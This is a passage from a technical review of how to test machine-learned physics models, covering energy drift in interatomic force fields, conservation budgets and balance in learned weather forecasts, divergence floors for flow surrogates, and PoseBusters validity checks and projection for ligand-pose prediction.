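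*EquiFiLM* (2026) reports runs of 1.5 picoseconds in which the energy stayed within a band about 0.18 meV per atom wide and drifted by only 0.004 to 0.010 meV per atom. The paper attributes the band to the finite time step. Such short runs are weak evidence about longer ones. If the 0.010 meV drift were real and continued at the same rate, it would reach about 7 meV per atom in a nanosecond, or a sixth of the kinetic energy at room temperature.

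To tell the wobble from a drift caused by non-conservative forces, a tester can halve the time step. The wobble should shrink to about a quarter of its size, while the drift should hardly change.

A test that needs less computation compares the predicted forces with differences in the predicted energy. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a public benchmark for force fields, places two atoms of the same element in empty space and varies the distance between them in steps of 0.01 ångström (Å, about the width of a small atom). Suppose the predicted energy is −3.000 eV at 1.99 Å and −3.004 eV at 2.01 Å. The slope is −0.004/0.02 = −0.2 eV/Å, so the atoms should repel each other with a force of 0.2 eV/Å. If the network predicts 0.25 eV/Å, the deviation is 0.05 eV/Å. The benchmark averages this deviation over distances and elements.

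Several models that derive forces from energies had small deviations, such as MatterSim at 0.013 eV/Å and M3GNet at 0.026. The direct-force model ORBv2 had a deviation of 9.8. SevenNet, which also derives its forces from an energy, had the largest deviation, 34.0. On a smooth curve, a derivative can't differ that much from the measured slope. The cause may be jumps or very steep stretches in the energy when the atoms are unusually close, or a fault in the calculation.

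This two-atom test also can't show whether forces are conservative, because any force that depends only on the distance between the atoms is the slope of some energy function. A high score therefore means that the forces don't match the slope of the energy the network predicts. Checking whether the forces do net work over a closed path requires more atoms or a constant-energy simulation.

A short simulation that starts from a structure similar to the training data could miss these changes in energy. *MLIP Arena* ran 5-picosecond simulations starting from structures in each model's training set. With direct-force models, the energy changed more when the atoms reached arrangements less like the training data, and the atoms moved further into such arrangements as the run went on. Models with energy-derived forces showed little of either effect.

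### What force errors leave out

Fu and colleagues trained several versions of one force field, eSEN, changing one design choice at a time. They then simulated 27 metals, each with one atom missing, at three temperatures, as well as seven large organic molecules. Each simulation covered 100 picoseconds. The table gives the average force error of four versions on ordinary test data.

| Version of eSEN | Force error, crystals (meV/Å) | Force error, molecules (meV/Å) | Conserved energy |
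|---|---|---|---|
| Forces from energy | 43.96 | 6.36 | Yes |
| Direct forces | 43.62 | 10.98 | No |
| Forces from energy, limited number of neighbours | 44.11 | 6.52 | No |
| Forces from energy, no smoothing at the cutoff distance | 44.69 | 6.33 | No |

On crystals, the direct version had the lowest force error of the four, but its energy still drifted. On molecules, it was also much less accurate, so the accuracy score would have been some warning.

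The last two rows show that deriving forces from an energy isn't enough to guarantee energy conservation. If each atom interacts only with its nearest 30 neighbours, the predicted energy can jump when one atom replaces another among the 30. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) found the same problem in a different force field. The version that predicts forces directly failed to conserve energy, as did a version that derives forces from an energy but uses an ordinary nearest-neighbour list. A version that lets neighbours enter and leave the list smoothly passed the test.

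Failing the conservation test can have practical consequences. The direct-force model eqV2 identified stable crystals almost as well as a larger eSEN, with scores of 0.815 and 0.831 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But on thermal conductivity, which depends on how the forces change as atoms move slightly, eqV2's error was 1.676 and eSEN's was 0.340. The two models differ in more than their forces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Fu and colleagues found that test error was a better guide to such properties among models that conserved energy than among models in general.

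Lee, Campbell and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ALIGNN 2.0* that a force field's energy drift depends more on how completely it was trained than on how it treats the cutoff distance. In silicon, their fully trained model drifted by thousandths of a meV per atom per picosecond. An incompletely trained copy of the same network drifted more than 100 times as fast, enough to add as much energy as the atoms' entire kinetic energy at room temperature within a few hundred picoseconds.

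All the forces in that study came from energies, so it doesn't show whether direct forces are safe. It conflicts with the last row of the table, because Lee and colleagues found no benefit from smoothing the cutoff, but the two groups agree that nearest-neighbour lists cause energy jumps. They used different networks and materials. A tester can't settle the question for a new force field from its design, so each trained version needs its own constant-energy run.

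### The case for fewer built-in laws

Some researchers get good results by building less physics into the network. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) dropped the built-in requirement that forces rotate with the structure and let the network learn this behavior from data. Their model had a thermal-conductivity error of 0.119, compared with 0.170 for the best eSEN model. However, they averaged its predictions over many orientations, which restores most of the symmetry, and derived its forces from a predicted energy.

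They are more cautious about direct forces. In their experience, direct-force models often do worse in actual use, even when their test errors are equal or better. They see little harm in using direct forces for relaxation, which moves the atoms to a nearby arrangement of lowest energy. The true forces are conservative, so a network that predicts them accurately must be nearly conservative too. When they relaxed about 257,000 crystals, 88% kept their original symmetry to within 0.1 Å with energy-derived forces, and 81% did with direct ones. With a tolerance of 0.01 Å, the figures were 70% and 16%.

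Bigi and colleagues recommend direct forces mainly for the early stages of training, or in combination with conservative forces. Fu and colleagues trained eSEN first on direct forces and then on conservative ones, which cut the training time by 40%. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) describes a combined simulation that uses direct forces, which are faster to compute, at every step and corrects them with conservative forces every few steps. The tester should measure the drift of the combined simulation, since that is what people will use.

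### Conserving the wrong energy

A force field can pass all these tests and still have the wrong energy. Suppose a mass of 1 hangs on a spring whose true stiffness is 1.18, but the force field uses a stiffness of 1. The mass starts at rest at x = 1. The force field's own energy, ½v² + ½x², stays at exactly 0.5. The true energy, ½v² + 0.59x², starts at 0.59. When the mass passes x = 0, its predicted speed is 1, so the true energy has fallen by 15% to 0.50, even though the conservation test still gives an error of zero.

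Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, give the general rule. The true energy changes at the rate

dH/dt = Σ vᵢ · (Fᵢ − Fᵢ*),

where vᵢ is the velocity of atom i, Fᵢ is the force from the force field and Fᵢ* is the reference force. An error at right angles to the motion changes nothing, while one along the motion adds or removes energy.

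In the simple spring, the true energy returns to 0.59 at the end of every swing. Kang and colleagues studied a spring with the same two stiffnesses, but occasionally corrected the force with a reference calculation. The force error stayed within the limit they had set, and the program solved the motion exactly, but the true energy still rose by an average of 52% across 16 simulations.

They found the same mismatch between force error and energy error in a simulation of lithium metal touching a battery electrolyte. They started from one arrangement of 474 atoms and changed only the directions in which the atoms were moving. After a quarter of a femtosecond, one set of directions gave an 11.6% larger maximum force error than the other, but its force errors had changed the true energy by 36.1% less. To detect this kind of error, a tester has to recompute the energy with the reference method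 at some points along the run, and the reference method has errors of its own.

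## Decide how much violation is too much

Testers should judge a violation against the amount found in the real system, which is not always zero. Real winds, for example, depart somewhat from the balance between the effects of the Earth's rotation and pressure differences. If they differ from the balanced wind by 2 m/s on average, a forecast whose winds differ by 5 m/s has too much imbalance, and one whose winds differ by 0 has too little. Testers should report the forecast's average difference minus the real one, here +3 or −2 m/s, and treat either sign as a fault.

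In practice, the "real value" comes from reference data that contain violations of their own, and the tester's calculation of it has some error. Both affect how much violation the tester can fairly call too much.

### Five weather models over ten days

Kasteleyn and colleagues apply this kind of two-sided target to five weather models. HRES is ECMWF's conventional forecast, which solves the equations of the atmosphere. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi learned to forecast from ERA5, and NeuralGCM combines an equation solver with neural networks. The learned models date from 2022 to 2024, so newer ones may score differently. The test uses one ten-day forecast from each model for every day of 2020, 366 in all, with ERA5 as the reference. The main measures are:

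- Dry-air drift: the slope of the best-fitting line through the total mass of dry air, in percent of the starting mass per day. The mass above each square metre is p/g (surface pressure divided by gravity) minus the water vapour.
- Water drift: the same slope for water vapour, minus the slope in ERA5 over the same days. If water rises by 0.30% a day in the forecast and by 0.12% in ERA5, the drift is +0.18% a day.
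- Energy drift: the same difference in slopes for the sum of heat, latent heat (the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses), wind energy and gravitational energy.
- Effective resolution: the wavelength at which the winds in the forecast fall below half the energy of the winds in ERA5, and stay there for five successive steps down in wavelength.
- Geostrophic excess: the RMSE between the forecast wind and the balanced wind, minus the same RMSE in ERA5. The eastward part of the balanced wind is −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y, where f is the strength of the rotation effect at that latitude, y is the distance north, and Φ is the height of a pressure level times gravity.
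- Hydrostatic excess: a check that the thickness of a layer of air fits its temperature, since warm air takes up more room. Between the 850 and 500 hPa pressure levels, the residual is |Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ − 152 T̄|, where T̄ is the layer's mean temperature in kelvins, adjusted for moisture. The score is the RMSE of this residual minus the RMSE in ERA5.

At 240 hours the results were:

| Model | Dry air (%/day) | Water (%/day) | Energy (%/day) | Effective resolution (km) | Geostrophic excess (m/s) | Hydrostatic excess (m²/s²) |
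|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.0101 | 112 | +0.17 | −1.7 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.0029 | 315 | −0.50 | −11.9 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.0023 | 1,127 | +2.08 | −19.5 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.0175 | 505 | +1.76 | −12.3 |
| FuXi | no humidity data | no humidity data | no humidity data | 3,128 | +28.79 | −33.6 |

The best possible effective resolution is 315 km for NeuralGCM, which has a coarser grid, and 112 km for the others.

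The atmosphere holds enough water to cover the Earth to a depth of about 25 mm, so GraphCast's drift of +0.18% a day adds about 0.045 mm a day, compared with the nearly 3 mm that evaporates daily. After ten days the forecast has about half a millimetre too much water, which hardly matters to someone planning next week. If the drift continued at that rate for a year, it would increase the water in the atmosphere by two-thirds, which would ruin a climate simulation.

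HRES loses 0.10% of its water a day, yet forecasters rely on it. With a tolerance of 0.05% a day, HRES would fail and only NeuralGCM would pass. Kasteleyn and colleagues find the loss unsurprising, because the developers of such systems aim for accuracy over days rather than closed budgets over years. If people already use a system successfully for a particular job, the size of its violation is a reasonable guide to what is tolerable for that job, but not for others.

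Totals can also hide errors that cancel. GraphCast's energy drift is the smallest in the table, smaller even than NeuralGCM's. But latent heat makes up about 2.4% of the atmosphere's energy, so its extra 0.18% of water a day adds about 0.004% to the total. For the total to fall by 0.0023%, the other kinds of energy must have fallen by nearly 0.007%. A tester should report the parts of a budget as well as the total.

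The 50% threshold in the effective resolution is a tolerance, and the ranking depends on it. At 240 hours, NeuralGCM resolves 315 km and Pangu-Weather 520 km if a wave has to keep half its energy. If it has to keep 90%, the figures are 2,502 km and 1,668 km, so Pangu-Weather ranks higher. (These figures come from a separate table, which also gives GraphCast 1,251 km at the 50% threshold, not 1,127 km.) Kasteleyn and colleagues reject the 90% threshold partly because it makes NeuralGCM look worse than a model they consider blurrier. That is a weak reason, because a threshold chosen to give the expected ranking can't count as evidence for that ranking. Reporting several thresholds would be safer.

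The tolerance can't come from the accuracy score either. Pangu-Weather's daily RMSE was only weakly correlated with the same day's physical measures, with R² never above 0.21. This compares days for a single model, so it doesn't show whether more accurate models violate constraints more or less than others.

A baseline that repeats the ERA5 atmospheric state from the start of each forecast for ten days would match or beat every model in the table. Like the motionless pendulum, it never changes, so its dry-air drift is zero. Its winds keep all their fine detail, and its imbalance is that of a real day. It misses the real changes in water and energy, but these errors nearly cancel over a whole year.

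### Residuals that are too small

FuXi would rank first on hydrostatic balance if smaller residuals were always better. Its residual is 33.6 m²/s² below ERA5's, while that of HRES, the physics-based model, is 1.7 m²/s² below. Since 152 m²/s² corresponds to one kelvin, FuXi's margin over ERA5 corresponds to about 0.2 K in layer temperature.

Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute the residual in ERA5 mainly to interpolation between levels and the merging of observations, rather than to real air being out of balance. Suppose a layer has a true mean temperature of 265.0 K, but averaging the few available levels gives 265.5 K. The residual is then 76 m²/s², even though the air is in perfect balance. This error is smaller when the temperature profile is smoother, so a blurred forecast can have a lower residual without better physics.

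GraphCast fits this explanation. Between 12 and 240 hours, its effective resolution worsened from 320 to 1,127 km and its hydrostatic excess fell from −4.0 to −19.5. FuXi is less clear, because its winds also have too much energy at the finest scales, which Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect is noise. The archive has no humidity for FuXi, so they left out the moisture adjustment for both FuXi and ERA5. For the other models, leaving it out changed the score by less than 5 m²/s², too little to explain FuXi's −33.6. Whatever the cause, the model with the smallest hydrostatic residual also has the worst geostrophic balance, by more than 26 m/s, so its small residual is not evidence of good physics.

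Differences in resolution account for much of the apparent difference in balance between models. Imbalance is concentrated in small features, so a blurred forecast has less of it. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of unbalanced to balanced wind in 48 forecasts each from GraphCast and two other learned models, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Compared with ERA5 at full resolution, GraphCast and Aurora looked slightly too balanced at most heights. For ArchesWeather, whose grid is six times coarser, the ratio was about 0.1 too low. Most of the differences disappeared when the researchers blurred ERA5 to match, weakening each wave until it had the same energy as the corresponding wave in the forecast.

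These forecasts were single steps of 6 or 24 hours, so the result doesn't cover drift over ten days. The blurring is also still a flaw. Matching the resolution shows whether the features left in the forecast are in balance, and the effective resolution shows how many are missing. NeuralGCM's geostrophic excess of −0.50 m/s might shrink in the same way, since its grid is nearly three times coarser than ERA5's.

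Smoothing the forecast instead of the reference can hide a real defect. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) describes a learned model with extra detail over one region. Its raw winds agreed poorly with the balanced wind, while those of conventional forecasts agreed better. After smoothing, its typical imbalance was close to that of the conventional forecasts. So its large-scale winds were sound, and the fault was in the fine detail that a regional model is run to provide.

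### Which reference to use

Kasteleyn and colleagues also test stability, using the rate at which air cools with height. They score each model by how far its distribution of cooling rates is from that in ERA5, so lower scores are better. At 240 hours, HRES scored 0.0025, worse than Pangu-Weather at 0.0012 and NeuralGCM at 0.0014. On this evidence, the two learned models reproduce the physics better than HRES, which is built from the equations.

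But Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM were trained on ERA5, while HRES starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, a separate estimate of the atmosphere's state. HRES outperformed the learned models when it was compared with that analysis instead of ERA5.

The measures of fine detail also favour models scored against their own data. The spectral residual, for example, is the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of forecast and reference wind energy across all wavelengths, so it penalises excess energy as well as missing energy. HRES scored 0.67 against ERA5, largely because it has more fine detail than ERA5 does, and 0.15 against its own analysis. GraphCast's score worsened from 2.37 against ERA5 to 2.97 against the HRES analysis, where it fell behind FuXi, which it had beaten against ERA5.

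One solution is to test each model against the reference it was trained on. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) does this for four learned models, using either ERA5 or another reanalysis, MERRA-2, as the truth. This is a fair test of whether a model has kept the physics in its training data. It is less suitable for ranking models, because they are no longer measured against the same standard. For a ranking, it seems better to test every model against both references and trust only the differences between models that appear with both.

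The choice of reference affects water drift measured over 12 hours, but not over ten days. Over ten days, GraphCast's drift is +0.18% a day against both ERA5 and the operational analysis. Over 12 hours, NeuralGCM's is +0.02% a day against ERA5 and +0.18% against the operational analysis, because a line fitted over so short a period is sensitive to small differences between the two starting states.

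### A score that belongs to the reference

NeuralGCM's dry-air drift, the smallest in the table, mostly reflects ERA5 data. The archive lacks NeuralGCM's surface pressure, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's pressure for the same hour. That pressure gives the total mass of air above a square metre, about 10,000 kg. Only the water vapour subtracted from it to get the dry mass, about 25 kg, comes from NeuralGCM.

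We can predict the score from this. If dry air in ERA5 is nearly constant, NeuralGCM's water drift of +0.018% a day should produce a dry-air drift of −0.018 × 25/10,000, or about −0.00005% a day. That matches the reported −0.0001% to within rounding. With borrowed pressure, GraphCast's drift would be about −0.0005% a day instead of −0.0031%.

Kasteleyn and colleagues acknowledge that, because the pressure is borrowed, this is not a strict test of the model's own budget. They argue that the long-term trends are still sound, because giving HRES borrowed pressure changed its dry-air drift only from +0.0003 to +0.0002. But HRES's own pressure hardly drifts, so there was almost no drift for the swap to mask. Repeating the swap with GraphCast or Pangu-Weather would be a better check. The water and energy scores depend less on the borrowed pressure, because there it only marks where the column of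 air ends.

### Set the tolerance above the measurement error

Even with perfect data, the calculation that measures a violation can produce one. Take a flow with eastward speed u = x² and northward speed v = −2xy. For a fluid that doesn't compress, conservation of mass requires zero divergence, meaning that no more fluid leaves any point than enters it. The divergence is the rate at which u changes eastward plus the rate at which v changes northward, here 2x − 2x = 0. A computer that knows the speeds only at points a distance h apart estimates the eastward rate as

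((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h.

The northward estimate is exactly −2x, so the measured divergence is h, the spacing between points. With points 0.1 apart, a flow with zero true divergence has a measured divergence of 0.1, and any tolerance below that would reject it. A measured divergence of zero would be a bad sign. For example, if v were −2xy − 0.1y, the measured divergence would be 0 but the true divergence would be −0.1.

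Li and colleagues define the floor as the violation a check reports for a field that satisfies the constraint exactly. They measured the floor of a divergence calculation on a triangular mesh by applying the calculation to a divergence-free field at nine mesh sizes. The floor shrank almost exactly in proportion to the mesh spacing. For a mesh like the one in their main test, they also predicted the floor from the mesh geometry and the formula for the field. The prediction was 1.337, and the measured value was 1.343.

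A tester can follow much the same steps for other laws:

1. Find a field that obeys the law exactly and resembles the outputs under test.
2. Run the measuring calculation on it, on the same grid. The reading is the floor.
3. Repeat on a finer grid. If the reading doesn't shrink, look for a mistake in the calculation.
4. Set the tolerance above the floor, at the smallest violation that would matter for the intended use.
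5. Run the calculation on the reference data. If they fail too, compare the outputs with the reference instead of with zero.

Li and colleagues had to take the last step for their surrogates of flow past a cylinder. Their reference simulation had substantial measured divergence, and they couldn't tell how much of it came from the calculation used to measure it, the solver or the flow itself. They therefore didn't judge whether the surrogates conserve mass, and failed a surrogate only if its divergence was more than 1.5 times that of the reference. Six trained copies of the main surrogate passed all 162 comparisons.

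Passing means only that the divergence is at most 50% worse than in the simulation. The researchers also planted faults in the surrogates to test this check. It caught faults at the boundaries and a failure to convert the output back into physical units. It missed a fault that multiplied the output by a constant, even when the constant was 4.

The verdict can be much firmer where a usable floor exists. For two simpler equations, one of them for the spread of heat, the floor was the conventional solver's drift in a conserved total. Six trained surrogates, each tested on four cases, exceeded that floor in all 24 tests.

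The same reasoning applies to the weather models' dry-air scores. GraphCast had the largest measured drift over the first 12 hours, +0.0091% a day, but this could come from the way its surface pressure was estimated. Kasteleyn and colleagues have to estimate surface pressure when a model provides only sea-level pressure. When they tested the estimate on HRES, whose true surface pressure they had, its 12-hour drift rose from 0.0004% to 0.0144% a day. That increase is larger than any model's drift, so the 12-hour figures can't be used to judge the models. Over 240 hours, the estimate didn't change HRES's drift at four decimal places, so GraphCast's drift of −0.0031% a day is probably real.

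### Conservation learned from the data

Matching the reference is an imperfect test, because a surrogate can pass it by imitation. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow*, trained networks to predict blood flow in the aorta. They had simulations for 46 patients and kept five for testing. To make divergences comparable between meshes, they multiplied each by the spacing between mesh points and divided it by the typical speed of the blood. On the test patients, one version of the network had an average divergence of 0.0027, compared with 0.0021 in the simulations. A tester could easily conclude that the network had learned to conserve mass.

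They then used pulsing flow in a straight tube, for which an exact formula exists. The measured divergence was about 0.0001 for the exact flow and about 0.1 for the predictions. The paper's text calls this a hundredfold gap, but the values differ by a factor of about a thousand. Even the version of the network given the exact velocity as one of its inputs did no better.

Cieślak and Czyżewski conclude that the good result on patients came from a pattern in the training data and isn't guaranteed in other cases. Their experiment doesn't quite test that, because they retrained the networks from scratch on 24 of the tube flows instead of running the patient-trained ones on them. It does show that nothing in the design enforces conservation, since the same design violated it badly on flows that conserve mass exactly. Running the patient-trained network on flows with a known formula would be a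 more direct test.

Cieślak and Czyżewski also measured a floor for their divergence calculation, and it varied widely between flows. On an artificial swirling flow with no true divergence, the reading was 0.01, about a hundred times the reading for the tube. Against a floor of 0.01, the patient result of 0.0027 would be too small to measure, but the tube flow's own floor is low enough to expose the violation in the tube. When they added random errors of 10% of the typical speed to the swirling flow, the reading rose to 0.12. The networks' divergence of 0.1 in the tube is therefore about what ordinary velocity errors would produce if nothing in the network made those errors cancel.

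## Apply pass-or-fail checks, and see what they are worth once systems are built to pass

A check with a tolerance passes a prediction if the violation is small enough and fails it otherwise. PoseBusters, a program widely used in drug design, applies such checks to predictions of how a small molecule sits in a protein.

Chemists call the small molecule a ligand, and its position and shape in the protein a pose. For decades they predicted poses with docking programs, which use physical rules to fit the ligand into a nearly rigid protein. Later they also used neural networks trained on experimental structures. Both methods are usually scored by the ligand RMSD (root-mean-square deviation). It applies the RMSE formula to the distances between the predicted and experimental positions of the ligand's atoms, after aligning the two binding sites. A pose with an RMSD within 2 Å counts as a success.

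A prediction can have a low RMSD and still contain a broken molecule. Suppose a ligand has 20 atoms, and a prediction places 19 of them perfectly and one 1 Å too far out. The RMSD is √(1/20) ≈ 0.22 Å, an excellent score, but a bond that should be 1.5 Å long may now be 2.5 Å, too long to hold the atoms together.

Martin Buttenschoen, Garrett Morris and Charlotte Deane published PoseBusters in 2024 to detect faults like this. They found that the learned docking methods often produced physically impossible poses and did poorly on proteins with unfamiliar sequences. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) cites the PoseBusters paper for the claim that the learned methods of the time also did no better than classical docking programs.

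The version that Dobles and colleagues used runs 24 checks, and a pose is valid only if it passes all of them. A few only confirm that the files load and that the program can read the chemistry. The rest cover:

- Identity: the ligand has the right formula and bonds, and all its atoms are connected.
- Chirality, or handedness: some carbon atoms can hold their neighbours in either of two mirror-image arrangements, and the prediction must have the right one. A similar check covers the arrangement around double bonds.
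- Internal shape: bond lengths and angles are normal, aromatic rings and double bonds are flat, no atoms of the ligand clash with each other, and its internal energy is not too high.
- Surroundings: the ligand is near the protein but doesn't overlap with it, or with water, metal ions or other bound molecules.

A well-formed ligand can pass every check even if it is in the wrong pocket of the protein. Testers therefore count a pose as a success only if it is physically valid and within 2 Å of the experimental pose.

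### How much the scores fall

Dobles and colleagues tested their own model, Pearl, a structure predictor from the company Genesis Molecular AI. One of their test sets was 702 complexes from Runs N' Poses, a public benchmark. The table gives success rates, with standard errors of one to two percentage points.

| Model | One random pose: within 2 Å | One random pose: also valid | Best of five: within 2 Å | Best of five: also valid |
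|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 79.0 | 67.9 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 77.6 | 61.1 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Boltz-1x | 71.7 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Boltz-1 | 70.8 | 39.9 | 76.5 | 58.4 |

Dobles and colleagues emphasise the best-of-five figures, where requiring validity lowers Pearl's score by only 0.7 points, and conclude that almost all its poses are plausible. But when one pose is chosen at random, the requirement lowers the score by 11.1 points, so about 14% of Pearl's accurate poses failed a check. In that setting, Pearl also loses its seven-point lead over Boltz-1x.

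The two kinds of figure differ so much because one valid pose in five is enough. The model generates 20 poses for each complex. If c of them succeed, the chance that a random draw of k poses includes at least one success is

1 − C(20 − c, k) / C(20, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose all 20 poses are accurate but only 10 are valid. For a single pose, requiring validity cuts the success rate from 100% to 50%. For the best of five, it cuts it to 1 − 252/15,504, or 98%.

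A chemist with a new drug has no experimental structure to show which of the five poses is best, and choosing the pose the model was most confident in did no better than choosing at random. The chemist can still run the validity checks, which don't require knowing the right pose. A useful figure would therefore be the accuracy of one pose chosen at random from those that pass.

Readers should also check that both scores in a comparison were calculated the same way. On the PoseBusters benchmark set, Dobles and colleagues report a 40% relative gain for Pearl over AlphaFold 3, from 60.4% to 84.7%. The 84.7% is for the best of five Pearl poses, but the 60.4% is for the single pose in which AlphaFold 3 was most confident. The paper also reports a comparison using one random Pearl pose, which gives a score of 65.4% and a relative gain of 8%.

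Requiring validity lowered Pearl's score more on a private set of 111 structures, which the company chose to be unlike the public training data. For one random pose, the score fell from 63.2% to 40.2%, so more than a third of Pearl's accurate poses were invalid.

Some misleading poses still pass the joint criterion. One of Pearl's poses had an RMSD of 1.99 Å, but a ring had flipped over and missed an important contact with the protein. A flipped ring can still have normal bond lengths and be perfectly flat. Dobles and colleagues therefore also report results at a threshold of 1 Å, where Pearl's joint score for one random pose is 55.0%.

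### Correct structures that fail

Some correct poses fail the checks. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) reports that PoseBusters can flag a normal contact with a metal ion as a clash because it uses the radii of neutral atoms. A metal ion is smaller than the neutral atom because it has lost electrons, and it attracts the atoms around it, so they can sit closer than those radii allow.

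Suppose a check flags any two atoms closer than 75% of the sum of their radii. Neutral magnesium and oxygen have radii of about 1.73 and 1.52 Å, so the limit is 0.75 × 3.25 = 2.44 Å. In real proteins, a magnesium ion usually sits about 2.1 Å from the oxygen atoms bound to it, so a perfect prediction would fail.

The checking software can also have bugs. Boltz, the project behind Boltz-1, has its own validity checks, and Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues found a fault in the one for flatness (*Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, 2026). Fixing it raised the validity scores of the Boltz models.

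A tester can measure the false-alarm rate by running every check on good experimental structures. If 5% of them fail, even a perfect predictor's expected joint score is only 95%. Reporting failures separately for each check also helps, because a model whose failures all involve metal contacts needs a different response from one that breaks bonds. False alarms do more damage when developers build the checks into the model, since the model may then push correct contacts apart to pass.

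### What forcing a constraint does to the error

Boltz-1x, for example, is built to pass physical checks. It is Boltz-1 with steering, a procedure that nudges each pose towards satisfying physical rules as the model generates it. Projection is a stricter method that replaces an output with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint.

Suppose 4, 3 and 3 mm of rain fell in three map cells, and a model predicts 5, 3 and 3. If the total has to be 10, the predicted total is 1 mm too high. The nearest forecast with the right total takes a third of a millimetre from each cell, which gives 4.67, 2.67 and 2.67. This correction reduces the sum of the squared errors from 1 to 0.44 + 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.67, but it also introduces errors in the two cells that the model had exactly right.

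Correcting the total in this way never raises the squared error, which falls by the square of the distance the forecast moves (here 3 × 0.33² = 0.33). The remaining 0.67 comes from dividing the rain wrongly among the cells, which a constraint on the total can't fix. A forecast of 0, 5 and 5 already adds up to 10, so projection doesn't change it, even though its squared error is 24.

If the total is wrong, projection can make the forecast worse. Suppose a faulty rain gauge puts the total at 12. Projection then adds a third of a millimetre to each cell, giving 5.33, 3.33 and 3.33, and the squared error doubles to 2.

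Projection can also raise the error when the constraint is correct but isn't a simple total. Suppose atoms A and B belong at 0 and 3 Å along a line and must be at least 3 Å apart. A model puts A at 1 and B at 0.5, which is too close together and in the wrong order. Projection removes the clash by moving the atoms to the nearest valid arrangement, which keeps the wrong order and puts A at 2.25 and B at −0.75. The squared error rises from 7.25 to 19.1.

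### Every structure valid, about as many ligands misplaced

*Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to whole molecular complexes. A complex of about 7,000 atoms has around 13 million constraints. The method takes the constraints one at a time, moves only the atoms involved, and goes through the whole list 20 times. Chen, Guo and colleagues also retrained Boltz-1 with the projection in place, so it needs 2 denoising steps instead of 200.

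The method of Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues, who include Deane from the PoseBusters team, requires no retraining. During the last 40 of 200 denoising steps, it pushes apart the atoms that overlap most and repairs the ligand's shape, moving atoms only a fraction of an ångström at a time. It leaves single metal ions out of the clash correction, which avoids the false alarm described above.

The table shows validity and accuracy on PoseBusters structures. The two papers use different subsets and settings, so each projection is comparable only with the model in the row above it.

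| Paper | Model | Valid | Ligand within 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Boltz-1 | 28% | 62% |
| Chen and colleagues | Retrained, with projection | 100% | 61% |
| Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues | Boltz-2 | 50% | 62% |
| Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues | Boltz-2 with projection | 100% | 62% |
| Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues | OpenFold-3 | 59% | 73% |
| Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues | OpenFold-3 with projection | 100% | 73% |

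Projection made every structure valid but hardly changed how many ligands were in the right place. This helps anyone who wants to run a simulation from the predicted structure, since overlapping atoms can wreck it. But a validity score of 100% no longer helps in choosing between models. On complexes of proteins with antibodies, validity rose from 0% for Boltz-1 to 100% for the model of Chen and colleagues, while accuracy at the interface, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. Boltz-2's structures were valid 89% of the time, and its interface accuracy was 0.55.

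Chen and colleagues also tested the projection without retraining. With two denoising steps, it raised validity from 63% to 100%, but overall accuracy, on a similar scale, fell from 0.592 to 0.589. Retraining with the projection raised accuracy to 0.632, close to the 0.641 of the original 200-step model. Both projected versions reached 100% validity, so the benefit of retraining is visible only in the accuracy score.

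The accuracy figures also depend on the software. When Chen and colleagues measured their ligand positions with a different program, 72% were within 2 Å instead of 61%.

The 100% in the lower half of the table is a best-of-five figure, because Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues count a target as valid if any of its five structures passes. They say their method reaches validity in practice but doesn't guarantee it. In a separate run on four targets, 19 of the 20 projected structures had no clashes, compared with none of the 20 without projection.

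Steering can produce valid structures that are badly wrong. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues compared Boltz-2 with Boltz-2x, its steered version. For one protein, the best of five poses from Boltz-2 had an RMSD of 1.37 Å. With steering, all five placed the end of the ligand outside its channel, and the best had an RMSD of 11.16 Å. This protein was one of two examples chosen to illustrate the problem, and average accuracy was about the same with and without steering.

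### Closing the budgets of a weather model

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, built conservation into FuXi, the weather model with the blurriest winds in the ten-day comparison above. They trained two versions on a coarser grid than the original. FuXi-base has no added physics. FuXi-physics makes four corrections after every six-hour step, in this order:

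1. Set negative moisture and rainfall to zero.
2. Adjust the moisture so that the global mass of dry air equals its starting value.
3. Multiply all rainfall by one factor, so that the change in the atmosphere's water matches evaporation minus rain.
4. Multiply all temperatures by one factor, so that the change in the atmosphere's energy matches what came in minus what went out.

Unlike the subtraction used earlier, multiplying changes cells with more rain by a larger amount and leaves dry cells dry. If the predictions are 5, 3 and 3 mm and the total must be 10 mm, multiplying each by 10/11 gives 4.55, 2.73 and 2.73 mm.

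The corrections cut the water residual by a factor of at least a million and the energy residual by a factor of about ten million. These reductions mainly confirm that the software works. FuXi-base's residuals were about as large as those in ERA5, so it would have passed a test that only required a match with the reference data.

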